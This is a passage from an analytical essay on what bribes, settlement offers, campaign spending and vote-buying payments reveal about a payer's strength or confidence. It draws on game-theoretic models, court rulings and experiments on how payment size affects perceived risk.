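Lukyanov warns in his informal discussion that a harsh intervention by a ruler of only moderate strength may look like a "signal of fear" and invite more attacks. In the equilibrium of his formal model, however, an intervention at the expected level always stops the attack, so it can't also provoke one.

The formal theory does allow for a fear that intervening will backfire, but evidence of that fear would be hard to observe. Angeletos and his co-authors describe an equilibrium in which opponents would respond to any increase in r by attacking more aggressively. Every ruler foresees this and leaves r alone, so a historian of such a country would find no interventions that backfired.

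The model also depends on what the ruler stands to lose. In Lukyanov's version, a weak ruler values his throne less than a strong one does, which is why the weakest don't fight for it. That assumption may fit a central bank with a failing currency better than a dictator who expects the rebels to kill him. Angeletos and his co-authors find that when survival is worth the same to every ruler, the rulers who intervene are the weakest of those who can still be saved. Intervention is then a much clearer sign of weakness, though it still works.

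Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan report in *Coordination and Policy Traps*, an earlier version of the same work, that the range of rulers who intervene shrinks as the other side's information becomes more precise. If the noise in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.02, only rulers with strength between 0.18 and about 0.21 intervene.

### Countersignalling

The strongest rulers in that game hold back from spending because they are already safe. Strong contenders may also hold back because paying would make them look weaker. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To call this countersignalling in *Too Cool for School?* (2002). People of middling quality send a costly signal to distinguish themselves from the worst, and the best distinguish themselves from the middling by not sending it. Countersignalling requires the audience to have some other information about quality, even if that information is unreliable.

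In a 1998 working paper, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To give the example of a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. Applicants are worth 100, 600 or 900 to the employer, and each type is equally common. The middle and best applicants have good grades and can mention them at no cost. The worst would have to lie, at an expected cost of 600. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises all of the best applicants, half of the middle ones and none of the worst.

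Suppose the employer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who does so gets 600. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of being taken for one of the best or one of the worst, which is worth 500 on average, so she mentions her grades. One of the best applicants would get 600 by mentioning her grades and 900 by keeping quiet, since her boss's praise shows that she isn't one of the worst. The worst applicants keep quiet too, because a lie would leave them with nothing. Only middling applicants therefore mention their grades, as the employer believed.

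A bribe can play the role of the grades in the interview example, and news from the front the role of the boss's reference. A middling contender pays because the news might be good or bad for him. A strong contender relies on the news instead, and an official who has watched his army take three towns should think better of him for not offering a bribe. This pattern holds unless the direct benefit of paying is quite large. In the interview example, the best applicants would still keep quiet about their grades if mentioning them earned a bonus of 200, because they would get 800 in total by mentioning them and 900 by keeping quiet. Similarly, a strong contender might choose not to offer a bribe even if it would bring him a useful ally.

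But if signaling becomes too expensive for middling contenders, they stop, and the strongest no longer gain by holding back, so they may start to signal. A large bribe may therefore come from a middling contender when money is easy to raise and from a strong one when it is scarce. An official who doesn't know how easily the contenders can raise money could badly misjudge the payer's strength.

Feltovich and colleagues also ran an experiment with two versions of a signaling game, one of which gave the audience extra information about the senders. Play began almost identically in both. The best senders learned to countersignal much of the time when the audience had the extra information, but almost never did when it didn't. The result shows that ordinary people can learn the logic through practice. It gives less reason to expect the same of a general who receives his first offer on the night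 of a coup, since he has had no practice. Even a strong contender also can't rely on his reputation in a remote province where nobody has heard of him.

### Gambling for resurrection

The payer who had almost no chance of taking the capital refused to buy the fifth commander because $284,000 was too much to spend on a small improvement in his chances. This reasoning assumes he could keep the money if he lost. A ruler who expects to lose everything if he is defeated may pay for even a small improvement.

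In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) analyse leaders who know more than their constituents about how a foreign intervention is going. A leader who will lose office if the war ends badly takes risks that he would have refused when he was secure. He has a reason to continue the war even at poor odds, because he would benefit from an unlikely victory and can hardly be punished further for a worse defeat.

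Bribery can be a gamble of this kind. Suppose a ruler can spend his soldiers' wages on buying enemy officers. The plan has a 25 percent chance of winning the war. If it fails, his unpaid soldiers desert and he loses. A ruler with a 60 percent chance of winning by ordinary means would be foolish to try it, but one with a 10 percent chance would more than double his prospects. An enemy officer who learns where the money came from should therefore put the payer's chance of winning no higher than 25 percent, whatever he thought before. At that estimate, with the earlier stakes, it would take $175,000 to bring him over.

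The contest for the capital changes in the same way if the $1 million includes the payer's own treasury and defeat would take all of it. Each payer must then weigh a larger chance of keeping what is left after buying the fifth commander against a smaller chance of keeping the whole $1 million without him. The payer whose other commanders each join with a probability of 10 percent would pay up to $929,000 for the fifth, if his treasury held that much. The limit is $545,000 in the even contest and about $49,000 for the payer who is nearly sure to win. It now falls steadily as the payer's strength rises, instead of peaking in the even contest.

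The weak payer can now meet the commander's price of $284,000, while the payer in the even contest needs to offer only about $31,000. A commander who received the larger sum could correctly conclude that the payer was close to defeat. He might still accept, because the money makes up for the danger. This helps explain why a ruler such as Bashar al-Assad might raise his soldiers' pay only days before he fled Damascus in 2024.

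A ruler's willingness to pay large bribes depends a good deal on whether he could leave with the money. If he has an aircraft waiting and an account abroad, every dollar he spends on bribes leaves him less to live on in exile, so large bribes should be rare. If he has no refuge, or his money is in a currency that his successor will abolish, he has no such reason to save it.

### Incumbents who spend more and do worse

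American elections provide a lot of evidence about people who spend because they are in trouble. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, Jacobson (1978) found that spending by challengers affected the outcome of the 1972 and 1974 races much more than spending by incumbents. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections*, Jacobson (1990) used data from eight elections and found that challengers to sitting members of the House of Representatives did better the more they spent, but incumbents received fewer votes and were more likely to lose the more they spent.

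Incumbents who spend more tend to get fewer votes because they spend more when they face a strong challenger, and strong challengers take votes from them. As Jacobson points out, nobody took this pattern to mean that the spending itself loses votes. Once he allowed for challengers' spending, incumbents' spending had a small positive relationship with their vote.

Heavy spending by an incumbent can be a sign of weakness even though the candidate with more money usually wins. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* reports that spending also rises as the margin of victory narrows. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of incumbents are safe, spend $200,000 against a challenger's $20,000, and win 99 percent of the time. The other half are under threat, spend $600,000 against $400,000, and win 70 percent of the time. The higher spender wins about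 85 percent of all races, but an observer who learns only that an incumbent has spent $600,000 should lower his estimate of the incumbent's chance of winning from 85 percent to 70.

He would reach the opposite conclusion if he compared the incumbent with the challenger instead of with other incumbents. An official weighing a bribe can likewise compare the payer's offer with a rival's or with the payer's own earlier offers. An offer larger than the rival's may encourage him, but one three times as large as last year's probably won't.

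Political scientists still argued about whether the incumbents' money helped them. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno tried to remove the effect of the threat by using each incumbent's spending in the previous election to estimate how much he generally tended to spend, and they found that incumbents got about as much from a dollar as challengers did. Jacobson repeated the analysis for five elections and found rough parity only in 1978, the year they had studied. He added that most losing incumbents had already spent more than the amount that, on Green and Krasno's estimates, should have saved their seats comfortably.

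Erikson and Palfrey (1993), in *The Spending Game*, replied that researchers had seriously underestimated how strongly an expected close race drives spending. After a different statistical correction, they found that incumbents' money had, if anything, a greater effect than challengers'. They also asked why incumbents would raise so much money if it were useless. Economists usually address this kind of problem by assigning the spending at random. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, reports that in five randomized tests by Gerber in two states, challengers' campaign mailings won votes and incumbents' had a negligible effect. This favours Jacobson's view, at least for mailings.

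Both sides of this dispute agree that threatened incumbents spend more, and for an official trying to interpret a payment, that matters more than the dispute itself. Erikson and Palfrey's argument that incumbents' spending is effective depends on it. Heavy spending can therefore improve a candidate's chances and still be a sign that those chances are poor.

### Settlements and bribed witnesses

If a company offers money to settle a lawsuit, the jury might take the offer as an admission that the claim is valid. Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using the offer that way when the parties dispute whether the claim is valid or how much it is worth. The advisory committee's notes, printed in the U.S. Code (2023), explain that such an offer may come from "a desire for peace rather than from any concession of weakness of position".

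The committee did not think this was always true. It wrote that the strength of the argument depends on the size of the offer relative to the claim, and that the public interest in encouraging settlements is a more consistently persuasive reason for the rule. Some settlement offers are good evidence of a weak case, but judges exclude them anyway so that people will feel free to make them.

How much a settlement offer shows about the payer's weakness depends on its size. Suppose someone sues a company for $1 million, and going to trial would cost the company $30,000 whatever the result. If the company cares only about averages, it will offer at most $30,000 plus $1 million times its own estimate of the chance that it will lose. It could offer $20,000 even if it were certain of winning, but it would offer $700,000 only if it put its chance of losing at 67 percent or more.

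The same reasoning applies to a besieged city. If storming it would cost the attacker $5 million in men and equipment, offering the garrison $2 million is little evidence of whether he expects to succeed, since he would save money even if he were certain of victory. The official needs to compare the payment with the cost of the fight it would avoid. A payment well above that cost is a stronger sign of weakness, unless the payer also gains something such as an undamaged port.

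Judges have been much more willing to draw conclusions from the bribery of witnesses. In *Moriarty v London, Chatham and Dover Railway* (England, 1870), a husband and wife sued over injuries to the wife, and the railway produced evidence that the husband had offered witnesses a share of the damages. The court granted a new trial on the ground of surprise but held that the evidence was admissible. In *McHugh v. McHugh* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1898), Fell quotes Chief Justice Cockburn's view that a party's suborning of false testimony is "strong evidence that he knew perfectly well his cause was an unrighteous one". In *Murray v. Chase* (Massachusetts, 1883), Morton reasoned that it is fair to infer that a man with a good case will not use corrupt means to support it. The notes to Rule 408 likewise exclude an attempt to buy off a prosecuting witness from the protection given to settlements.

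The difference in treatment makes sense because a settlement saves defendants legal fees whether their case is good or bad, while false testimony is worth far more to the party who would otherwise lose. Suppose that in a $100,000 claim, false testimony would raise the chance of winning from 95 to 97 percent for a plaintiff with a strong case and from 20 to 50 percent for one with a weak case. The first plaintiff gains $2,000 on average and the second $30,000. If the bribe and the risk of punishment together cost $10,000, only the plaintiff with the weak case will pay.

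Still, Morton's inference is too confident. A plaintiff may have a true claim but no honest witness to prove it, or may believe that the other side has already bought the jury. Fell allows for this when he says that such misconduct tends to show either that a party knows his case is unjust or that he is unwilling to rely on its truth. He also cites an earlier Pennsylvania ruling that the jury should scrutinize the briber's other evidence carefully but may not simply disregard it.

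An official in a struggle for power has less need to resolve that ambiguity, because he wants to know whether the payer expects to win, not whether the payer deserves to. A candidate who bribes the returning officer to falsify the count probably doubts that an honest count would elect him. He may be wrong, and he may have paid only because he heard that his opponent had already bribed the officer.

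## Cash now or a reward after victory

A payer who doubts he will win can still make a large offer if he only has to pay when he wins. The terms of an offer can therefore be evidence of his confidence even when the amount is not.

Let q be the payer's estimate of the chance that he wins, and p the recipient's estimate of the same chance. Suppose p is 0.5 and the payer promises $100,000 on victory. To the recipient, the promise is worth the same as $50,000 in cash now. Its expected cost to the payer depends on q.

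| Payer's own estimate (q) | Average cost of promising $100,000 | Cost of paying $50,000 in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.2 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The confident payer saves $30,000 by paying cash, and the pessimist saves the same amount by promising a reward after victory. A payer prefers cash when he is more optimistic than the recipient about the payer's chances, and prefers to promise when he is less optimistic. Either offer is just enough to bring over an official who puts those chances at 50 percent, if the stakes are the same as in the Taliban commander example.

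This arithmetic is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the payer would keep the promise and that cash keeps its value whoever wins. The second assumption is doubtful for the notes of a collapsing regime and perhaps for an AI system's funds. If the money becomes worthless when the payer loses, cash is like the promised reward in that it has value only if the payer wins.

Suppose that confident payers and pessimists are equally common, that their estimates are accurate, and that each chooses the cheaper terms. An official who understands this should raise his estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 when he is offered cash and lower it to 0.2 when he is offered a promise. But at 0.2 he would no longer accept the promise, and persuading him would take $200,000 in cash. A pessimist with $50,000 to spare therefore has a strong reason to pay it and pass for a confident man. If half of the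 pessimists do so, a cash offer should raise the official's estimate only to 0.6, and if all of them do, his estimate should stay at 0.5.

Confident payers also have reasons to promise a reward after victory instead of paying cash now. Some will be rich only once they control the treasury. Others want the recipient to have a stake in their victory, or fear losing both the war and the money more than the recipient does. In *Buying an Influencer with Binding Promises*, Tonguc and Ozbay (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which candidates could buy an influencer's endorsement with cash or with a payment conditional on winning. Both sides had full information, so a promise was not a sign that the candidate privately doubted winning. They made fewer deals than pure self-interest predicts, and the deals they made were overwhelmingly for payment on winning. Tonguc and Ozbay attribute the results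 to the influencers' concern for fairness.

### Payers whom nobody believes

Cash can also be a sign that the payer's promises are worthless. Hanusch and Keefer (2013), in *Promises, promises*, model two parties that can pay voters before an election or promise them benefits afterwards. Only some groups of voters believe the promises. Money spent on buying votes can't be spent on public goods, but promises of public goods win support only from voters who believe them, so a party with fewer believers gives up less by paying cash. Parties that few people believe therefore buy votes from more groups and pay each group more. They don't buy votes from groups that believe them, provided that cash is worth no more to voters than later benefits and reaches fewer of a group's members.

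In the equilibrium of this model, both parties choose the same policies and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. Cash payments rise as credibility falls, but the chance of winning does not change. A voter would therefore be mistaken to take a generous payment as evidence that the party will win.

Hanusch and Keefer cite some evidence consistent with the idea that parties buy votes when voters doubt their promises. Party machines in Argentina directed payments to the voters likely to be most skeptical of their promises. In the United States, parties targeted immigrants, who barely knew them. Vote buying is also widespread in sub-Saharan Africa, where many parties are weak and short-lived. These patterns don't isolate the effect of credibility, since skeptical voters may also be poorer and so value a small sum more.

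The earlier arithmetic can include distrust. Suppose the payer intends to keep his promise of $100,000, but the recipient, whose p is still 0.5, isn't sure he will.

| Chance, in the recipient's view, that a victorious payer would keep his word | Cash worth as much to the recipient as the promise | Payers who save by paying cash |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | those who put their chances above 50% |
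| 60% | $30,000 | those who put their chances above 30% |
| 30% | $15,000 | those who put their chances above 15% |

A pessimist who gives himself a 20 percent chance of winning would rather promise a reward if people trust him, but pay cash if they think he is only 30 percent likely to keep his word. Cash from a widely distrusted payer is therefore very weak evidence of confidence. A payer who intends to cheat prefers to promise whatever his chances of winning, because the promise costs him nothing, so a promise may come from a pessimist or a liar.

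A payer may offer cash now because he is confident of winning or because people wouldn't believe his promise of a later reward. To judge which is more likely, the recipient can start with the payer's record. If the payer has rewarded his supporters after earlier victories, a promise would probably have been enough, so his choice of cash is better evidence that he expects to win than a newcomer's would be. A newcomer has no such record and may have to pay cash however confident he is.

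The recipient can also find out what other people accept from the payer. If experienced officers have joined him for only a promise of reward, they must think he is fairly likely to win and to pay them, unless they had other reasons to join. If even his old associates insist on cash, the recipient has reason to worry. Party machines, as Hanusch and Keefer describe them, can make credible promises to their own members and still have to pay outsiders in cash, so cash offered to a stranger is less of a warning than cash offered to a friend.

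Who proposed the terms also matters. A payer who offers cash unprompted may be confident, but if the recipient refused a promise and demanded cash, the payment mainly reflects the recipient's distrust. A neutral bank could remove that distrust by holding the $100,000 and releasing it to the recipient only if the payer won. If the payer still preferred to hand over $50,000 now, he would be showing confidence, or at least paying to appear confident. In a civil war, however, it may be hard to find a bank that both men trust and that the winner cannot raid.

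### Two parties bidding for the same votes

The recipient may also have an offer from the other side. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004) analyzes two parties that take turns raising their offers to voters. A party can buy control of a vote with an up-front payment. It can also make a campaign promise, which it must honor if it wins, however the voter voted. Each party's budget limits its payments and promises together. A party whose cash offer is outbid can use that money elsewhere.

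Dekel and colleagues prove that the same party wins in every equilibrium and that the loser never pays anything, although it may make promises. Allowing promises alongside cash doesn't change who wins, but it can change what the winner pays. In one example, one party has a budget of 90 and the other has 30, and three voters lean very slightly towards the richer party. With only cash, the richer party wins without paying, because the poorer one would lose money by bidding. If promises are also allowed, the poorer party can promise 10 to each voter at no cost to itself, and the richer one then has to pay 10 to two of the voters.

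When only promises are allowed, both the budgets and the voters' preferences matter. Suppose one party has $80,000 and starts with a majority, while its rival has $100,000 and would have to promise $10,000 to win that majority over if nobody else promised anything. The rival wins because its budget is larger by more than $10,000. If the parties are unsure of each other's budgets, the loser promises its entire $80,000 and the winner promises $90,000. A voter comparing the two promises would see little difference between the party about to win and the one about to lose.

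If the parties can instead pay cash, and voters care very little about how they vote, the party with the larger budget wins at almost no cost. When voters care more, as legislators may, their preference for a party helps it more, but still less than money does. When budgets are large, raising a voter's preference for a party by the equivalent of $1 helps the party about as much as adding 50 cents to its budget.

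In this theory, losers make no cash payments, so an actual cash payment is perfect evidence of victory. But the recipient doesn't need the evidence, because everyone already knows the budgets and can work out who will win. Voters in the model follow a fixed rule that compares the cash, the promises and their own preferences, and they don't draw conclusions from offers.

A regime crisis violates most of these assumptions. Neither side knows how much the other can spend, so a contender may pay several officers before learning that he was always going to lose. No court makes an officer deliver his troops or the victor deliver the reward. Nothing keeps promises within a budget either, and no such limit applied to Didius Julianus when he promised the Praetorian Guard money for the Roman throne in 193. In an earlier draft, Dekel and colleagues explain that they imposed the limit to prevent a party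 with almost no money from making "outrageous and impossible promises" and so raising the price for its rival.

### One buyer and the order of approach

*Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) removes the rival and lets the sellers think strategically. A leader wants a committee to pass a policy that all its members dislike. She approaches them one at a time, and any member who accepts her offer gives her control of his vote. She offers either cash up front or a promise to pay if the policy passes.

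Suppose that she needs two votes out of three, that passing the policy is worth $80,000 to her, and that it would cost the three members $40,000, $60,000 and $90,000. She can't pass it with promises. If she promises the mildest opponent $40,000, success would leave her only $40,000, which is too little to compensate either of the others. Each of them knows that his refusal would stop the policy, so neither will sell his vote cheaply.

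Cash works because she can't get it back. Once she has paid the mildest opponent $40,000, passing the policy is again worth the full $80,000 to her. She then approaches the strongest opponent, who accepts almost nothing because he knows that if he refuses, she will pay the remaining member $60,000 and win anyway. The policy costs her little more than $40,000 in total. If she had gone to the remaining member second, he could have demanded his full $60,000, because replacing him would have cost her $90,000.

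If the policy is worth $120,000 to her, she can pass it with promises that cost almost nothing in total. She starts with the strongest opponent, whom she does not need, and then approaches the mildest. Making offers to everyone at once would cost her $100,000, because she could no longer use one member as a threat against another.

Chen and Zápal therefore warn against taking a low price for votes as a sign of weak opposition. A low offer to an official may mean that the payer can win without him. In this example, a leader who values the policy at less than $60,000 buys nobody, one who values it between $60,000 and $100,000 has to pay substantial cash, and one who values it at more than $100,000 pays almost nothing. A member who receives $40,000 in cash can be sure that the policy will pass, but he can tell that the leader isn't among the strongest.

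Secrecy can help her further. If members cannot see whether others have refused, the mildest opponent can no longer demand $40,000, because the leader could still buy the other two after he turned her down. Chen and Zápal find an equilibrium in which she buys those two for almost nothing and keeps him in reserve as a threat. Bribes in a coup are usually secret, so this version may be more relevant.

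Chen and Zápal find that promises cost almost nothing and that cash payments can be substantial. In Dekel and colleagues' model, by contrast, promises can be expensive for the winner and cash payments are tiny. Chen and Zápal attribute the difference to the rival buyer and to voters who don't act strategically. An official therefore can't tell from theory whether a cash offer should be large or small unless he knows whether the other side is bidding too.

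Chen and Zápal also assume that the members are patient, that everyone knows how much each person stands to gain or lose, and that the leader has enough money to make her threats credible. Most importantly, they assume that a member who sells a vote can't go back on the deal. But a colonel can take the money and then accept a better offer from the palace, and the payer may not find out until the colonel's tanks fail to arrive.

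### When neither side is bound

Cash is a weaker inducement if an official can take it and stay loyal. With the stakes given earlier, $50,000 lowers his threshold belief from 0.60 to 0.50 only if he has to join the payer to keep it. If he can keep it either way, it adds the same amount to both choices, and his threshold remains 0.60. The cash can then bring him over only by changing his beliefs, making him grateful, or making him afraid of what the payer will do if he cheats.

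A contingent reward doesn't have this weakness, because the officer must join to earn it. If he trusts the promise, another $100,000 on victory lowers his threshold to 0.50, even when nobody can enforce the deal against him. A confident payer may therefore choose a promise over cash because he distrusts the recipient. The payer could also hand over cash after the officer has moved his troops but before the outcome is known, though the officer would then have to trust him for those few hours.

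Candidates offer money for votes, and voters respond, even when neither side has to keep its word. *Incomplete Political Contracts with Secret Ballots* (Kamei, 2020) reports an experiment with 476 participants in which two candidates competed for the votes of five people. The winner received 300 points and the loser 100. Voters could take one candidate's money and secretly vote for the other, and winners could break their promises. If everyone were selfish and expected the same of others, no candidate would pay for votes and no winner would keep a promise. Yet candidates made offers even in a single election between strangers, and the offers affected how people voted. The average amount winners paid after the election did not differ significantly from the average cash offer before it, though both were far below 100 points.

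Offers grew substantially when the same people played ten elections together, which suggests that people find unenforced bargains more attractive when they expect to meet again. An officer deciding whether to betray a government risks much more than a few points, and he may never deal with the payer again.

### After the victory

Before the capital falls, the payer needs the officer's help. Afterwards he has the capital, and he can keep whatever he doesn't pay. He has a selfish reason to honor the promise only if he would lose more by breaking it than by paying. If he breaks it, he could lose the officer's future service and the trust of others whose help he still needs, and the officer could harm him. If avoiding all of this is worth $30,000 to him, he has no selfish reason to pay $100,000.

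A larger promise may therefore be harder to believe. Suppose again that the payer adds $100,000 to the official's reward, making it $200,000. If the official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the payer will honor the larger promise, and that otherwise he will get nothing, his threshold stays at 0.60 instead of falling to 0.50. If he puts that chance at 30 percent, his threshold rises to 0.65, and the smaller reward, which he trusted, would have persuaded him more easily.

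A defector's position after the victory depends on what he has sold. A finance official who understands the tax system, or a general who still commands loyal troops, remains useful and perhaps dangerous. Someone who defects early may also have some protection while the payer is still recruiting, because a broken promise would deter other recruits. But the victor may regard all of them as men who change sides for money.

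Taking cash up front reduces the risk of being cheated but doesn't remove it, since a ruler who can refuse to pay a reward can often also confiscate a bribe. The commander who opens the last gate has nothing left to withhold afterward, so he has the most reason to insist on cash and move it abroad before he acts.

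## What people infer from being paid: the experiments

Signaling theories assume that people who receive an offer ask why the payer made it. Most experiments that test this assumption come from medicine, where the hidden fact is the danger of the task rather than the strength of the payer.

### Pay and danger in medical studies

The boards that approve medical research often object to high pay for volunteers because they fear it will make volunteers overlook the risks. Cryder, London and colleagues (2010), in *Informative inducement*, tested whether it might make volunteers more wary instead. In three experiments, higher payments made people more willing to join a study, but also made the study seem riskier and led people to spend longer reading about the risks.

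In the first experiment, as Relias Media's *High pay* describes it, people read about a study of transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic fields to stimulate nerve cells in the brain. One group read that volunteers would get $25, and another that they would get $1,000. The $1,000 group rated the procedure as significantly riskier on a seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, people believed the recruitment was real. They were offered $25, $100 or $1,000 for either magnetic stimulation or a simple blood draw, and could click through further pages about the study before deciding. People considering magnetic stimulation spent three and a half minutes reading when the pay was $1,000 and one minute when it was $25. Higher pay also led people to read more about the blood draw, which most of them must have known well.

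The reading times are weaker evidence than the ratings. Larger payments made people especially likely to read about contraindications, the conditions that make a procedure unsafe for some patients. Someone who badly wants $1,000 has good reason to check whether he qualifies, even if he thinks the study is safe. Cryder and colleagues prefer to explain the reading as vigilance, because people read more about magnetic stimulation than about the blood draw but were less willing to undergo it. But that difference between procedures doesn't show why people read more when the pay was higher.

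In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the payment was "appropriate for the level of risk", and the link between pay and perceived risk became stronger, according to St. Louis Beacon's *Clinical trial subjects link pay with risk levels* (2010). So people drew a firmer conclusion from the payment when told how the payer had chosen the amount.

Experienced volunteers describe the same reasoning. *Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* reports interviews with healthy participants in drug trials. Harry said that if a study offered him $10,000, he would first wonder why it paid so much. Sherrie had enrolled in a study that paid $4,000 even though its possible side effects included cancer and strokes, and she thought the payment was a reason to think carefully about the study.

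An official could react to a bribe as Harry would. Suppose the official has the Taliban commander's stakes, and he infers from the size of a $50,000 offer that the penalty for joining a loser is equivalent to $325,000, not the $200,000 he had assumed. His threshold belief then stays at 0.60 instead of falling to 0.50, so the payer gains nothing from the bribe, even though the official's estimate of who will win hasn't changed.

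### Studies that found less

Hoffart and Scheibehenne (2019), in *Pill or bill?*, asked 483 people online to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that was considering a trial of an Ebola vaccine in 1,000 women. People who read that each woman would be paid $500 expected 170 side effects on average, while those who read that each would be paid $10,000 expected 237.

These averages leave out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers in each group. Hoffart and Scheibehenne planned this exclusion before collecting the data. When they included everyone, the data were inconclusive about whether pay mattered. They suspect that the many people who answered 0 or 1,000 weren't taking the task seriously. That is plausible, but the result depends on excluding the extreme answers.

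Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the money. When the payment was $9,500 higher, respondents expected 67 more side effects per 1,000 women, or about 0.07 per woman. That added risk would outweigh the extra pay only for a woman who would need more than about $140,000 to accept a typical side effect. The side effects in the description she would have read ranged from a day of nausea to persistent migraines, so probably few women would need that much. The respondents seem to have weighed risk against pay in a similar way. Those who expected more side effects were slightly less willing to approve the trial, but people were more willing to approve it at $10,000 than at $500.

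Bentley and Thacker (2004) found no relationship between pay and perceived risk among students at five American pharmacy schools. Hoffart and Scheibehenne suggest that the difference may lie in the questions. Cryder and colleagues asked how risky a study seemed in general, while Bentley and Thacker combined five questions about how likely and how severe the bad outcomes would be. The pharmacy students had also read a consent form that described the risks, and they were probably better than most people at understanding one, so they probably had little to learn about the risks from the pay.

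The largest of these studies suggests that only some people draw the inference. Leuker, Samartzidis and colleagues (2020), in *When money talks*, gave 1,428 people in an online survey a similar description of an Ebola vaccine trial, with pay of £50, £1,000 or £10,000. On average, the amount made no clear difference to the number of side effects they expected. The researchers then divided people according to which payment they considered more ethical. Their estimates imply the following numbers of women with side effects, out of 100:

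| Respondents | Expected at £1,000 | Expected at £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought £10,000 more ethical (50%) | 23 | 22 |
| Thought £1,000 more ethical (27%) | 18 | 24 |
| Thought them equally ethical (23%) | 23 | 21 |

Only the people who disapproved of the higher payment expected more harm from the study that offered it. They tended to be better educated and better with numbers than those who approved of it. Leuker and colleagues suggest that numerate people may be more inclined to think that higher pay comes with greater risk.

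This result is fragile. The difference between the two main groups was about 7 women in 100, but the data were compatible with anything from almost no difference to 14 in 100. People stated their ethical views at the end of the survey, after estimating the side effects at every level of pay, so some may have disapproved of the £10,000 payment because it had already made them suspicious.

People in this survey expected about as many side effects at £50 as at £1,000, so low pay did not reassure them. George Loewenstein, one of Cryder's co-authors, had suggested in Washington University in St. Louis' *Human guinea pigs link pay and risk levels* that people assume poorly paid studies are safe. If Leuker and colleagues are right, some people notice when a payment becomes strangely high, but people don't adjust their beliefs steadily as it rises.

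### Paying people to be vaccinated

During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics of paying people to get vaccinated feared that the money would make people suspicious of the vaccine. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested this in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (2023). They used a trial in which researchers had randomly offered 1,131 Swedes about $24 for a first dose and offered another 3,888 nothing. The offer increased vaccination within 30 days by 4 percentage points.

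About six months after the trial ended, 3,238 participants answered a survey. Those who had received the offer scored 0.03 standard deviations lower on an index of how safe and effective they thought the vaccines were. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.12 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move someone from the middle of the unpaid group to about the 45th percentile. People who had received the offer were also no less likely to take a second dose, for which nobody paid them.

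A second experiment covered 3,062 people in American states that had run vaccine lotteries or given out rewards. Most didn't know about these programs, so the researchers could tell a random half about them and compare the two halves' beliefs about five days later. The informed half thought the vaccines slightly safer and more effective, by 0.03 standard deviations, but this difference could again be due to chance. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of the research, likewise found little support for the fear that payments undermine vaccination.

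These tests are much larger and more careful than the medical studies, but the payments in them were small. By the time of the Swedish survey, people had been hearing about the vaccines for over a year, so they were unlikely to infer much more from an offer of $24. Schneider and colleagues also point out that their sample included few people who were strongly hesitant about vaccines.

A trial in the German city of Ravensburg shows how easily one could mistake a practical problem for suspicion. In *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025) studied nearly all of the city's adults, 41,548 people. At half of the addresses, the city offered one resident up to €40 for getting vaccinated at public events. The offer had no clear effect on those who received it. But 154 of the 15,754 other residents of those addresses got a booster at the events, compared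 with 199 of 15,762 at addresses without an offer.

The whole shortfall came from the first event, which had long lines, and it disappeared when Ternovski and colleagues counted boosters at events that the city added later. They suggest that people may have expected a crowd of paid visitors and decided to come another day. Nobody asked the residents what they thought of the vaccine, so we can't tell from the trial whether the money made neighbors and families doubt it.

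### When a reward is bad news

Bénabou and Tirole's theory can explain why pay might worry people in one setting and not in the other. In one version of their model, the worker has only a hint of how unpleasant a job is. Suppose doing the job costs him the equivalent of $20 if it is easy and $60 if it is hard. His hint is always reassuring if the job is easy, but if it is hard, the hint is reassuring half the time and worrying otherwise. The job is worth $150 to the employer either way.

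An employer with an easy job offers $20, and the worker accepts. An employer with a hard job could also offer $20 and hope the worker thinks the job is easy. That would work half the time, leaving the employer with $65 on average. Offering $60 gets the job done for certain and leaves him with $90, so he offers $60. A worker who receives the larger offer can conclude that the job is hard, even if his own hint was reassuring, and he accepts because the money compensates for the difficulty.

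Bénabou and Tirole prove that in this version of the model, a larger reward lowers the worker's opinion of the task but still makes him more likely to do it, since the employer would not pay more to get less work. But the lower opinion outlasts the reward, so the worker may be less willing to do the job later without one. In the *Bad News* experiment, most participants correctly took high rewards as a sign of a difficult task, though the rewards also motivated them directly.

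So a payer who knew exactly how an official would interpret a bribe would never offer one that drove him away. Bribes backfire when the payer misjudges the official, for example by not knowing that the official was about to join for free.

A payer's knowledge of the risks is likely to affect the offer in a drug trial but not in a vaccination campaign. A company that knows its drug is dangerous may need to pay more for volunteers. A health agency in a pandemic wants people vaccinated whether they are hesitating because they are afraid or because they are busy, and it would offer $24 in either case. Its offer is therefore about as likely for a riskier vaccine as for a safer one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so people who inferred nothing about safety from it were reasoning well.

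### Campaign cash in Kenya

Kenyan politicians hand out cash before elections even though the ballot is secret and parties can do little to check how anyone votes. Kramon (2016), in *Electoral Handouts as Information*, argues that the cash works because voters infer from it what a candidate will do for them after the election. To test this, he played people a recording of two friends discussing a campaign rally. According to his project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the sample was 1,000 people in several provinces.

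In Kramon's published script, the candidate talks about education, roads, clean water, jobs and corruption. In one version, the speaker adds that campaign workers went through the crowd with cash and that a friend of his got 500 shillings. Kramon chose at random who heard about the cash. The listeners received none of it, so any effect of hearing about it must come from what they inferred rather than from being paid.

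Listeners who heard about the handouts supported the candidate substantially more, and this effect was strongest among the poorest. Hearing about the handouts also made listeners more likely to expect private benefits from him later. Kramon had asked whether he would provide jobs for "people like me" and help with medical bills, school expenses and emergencies.

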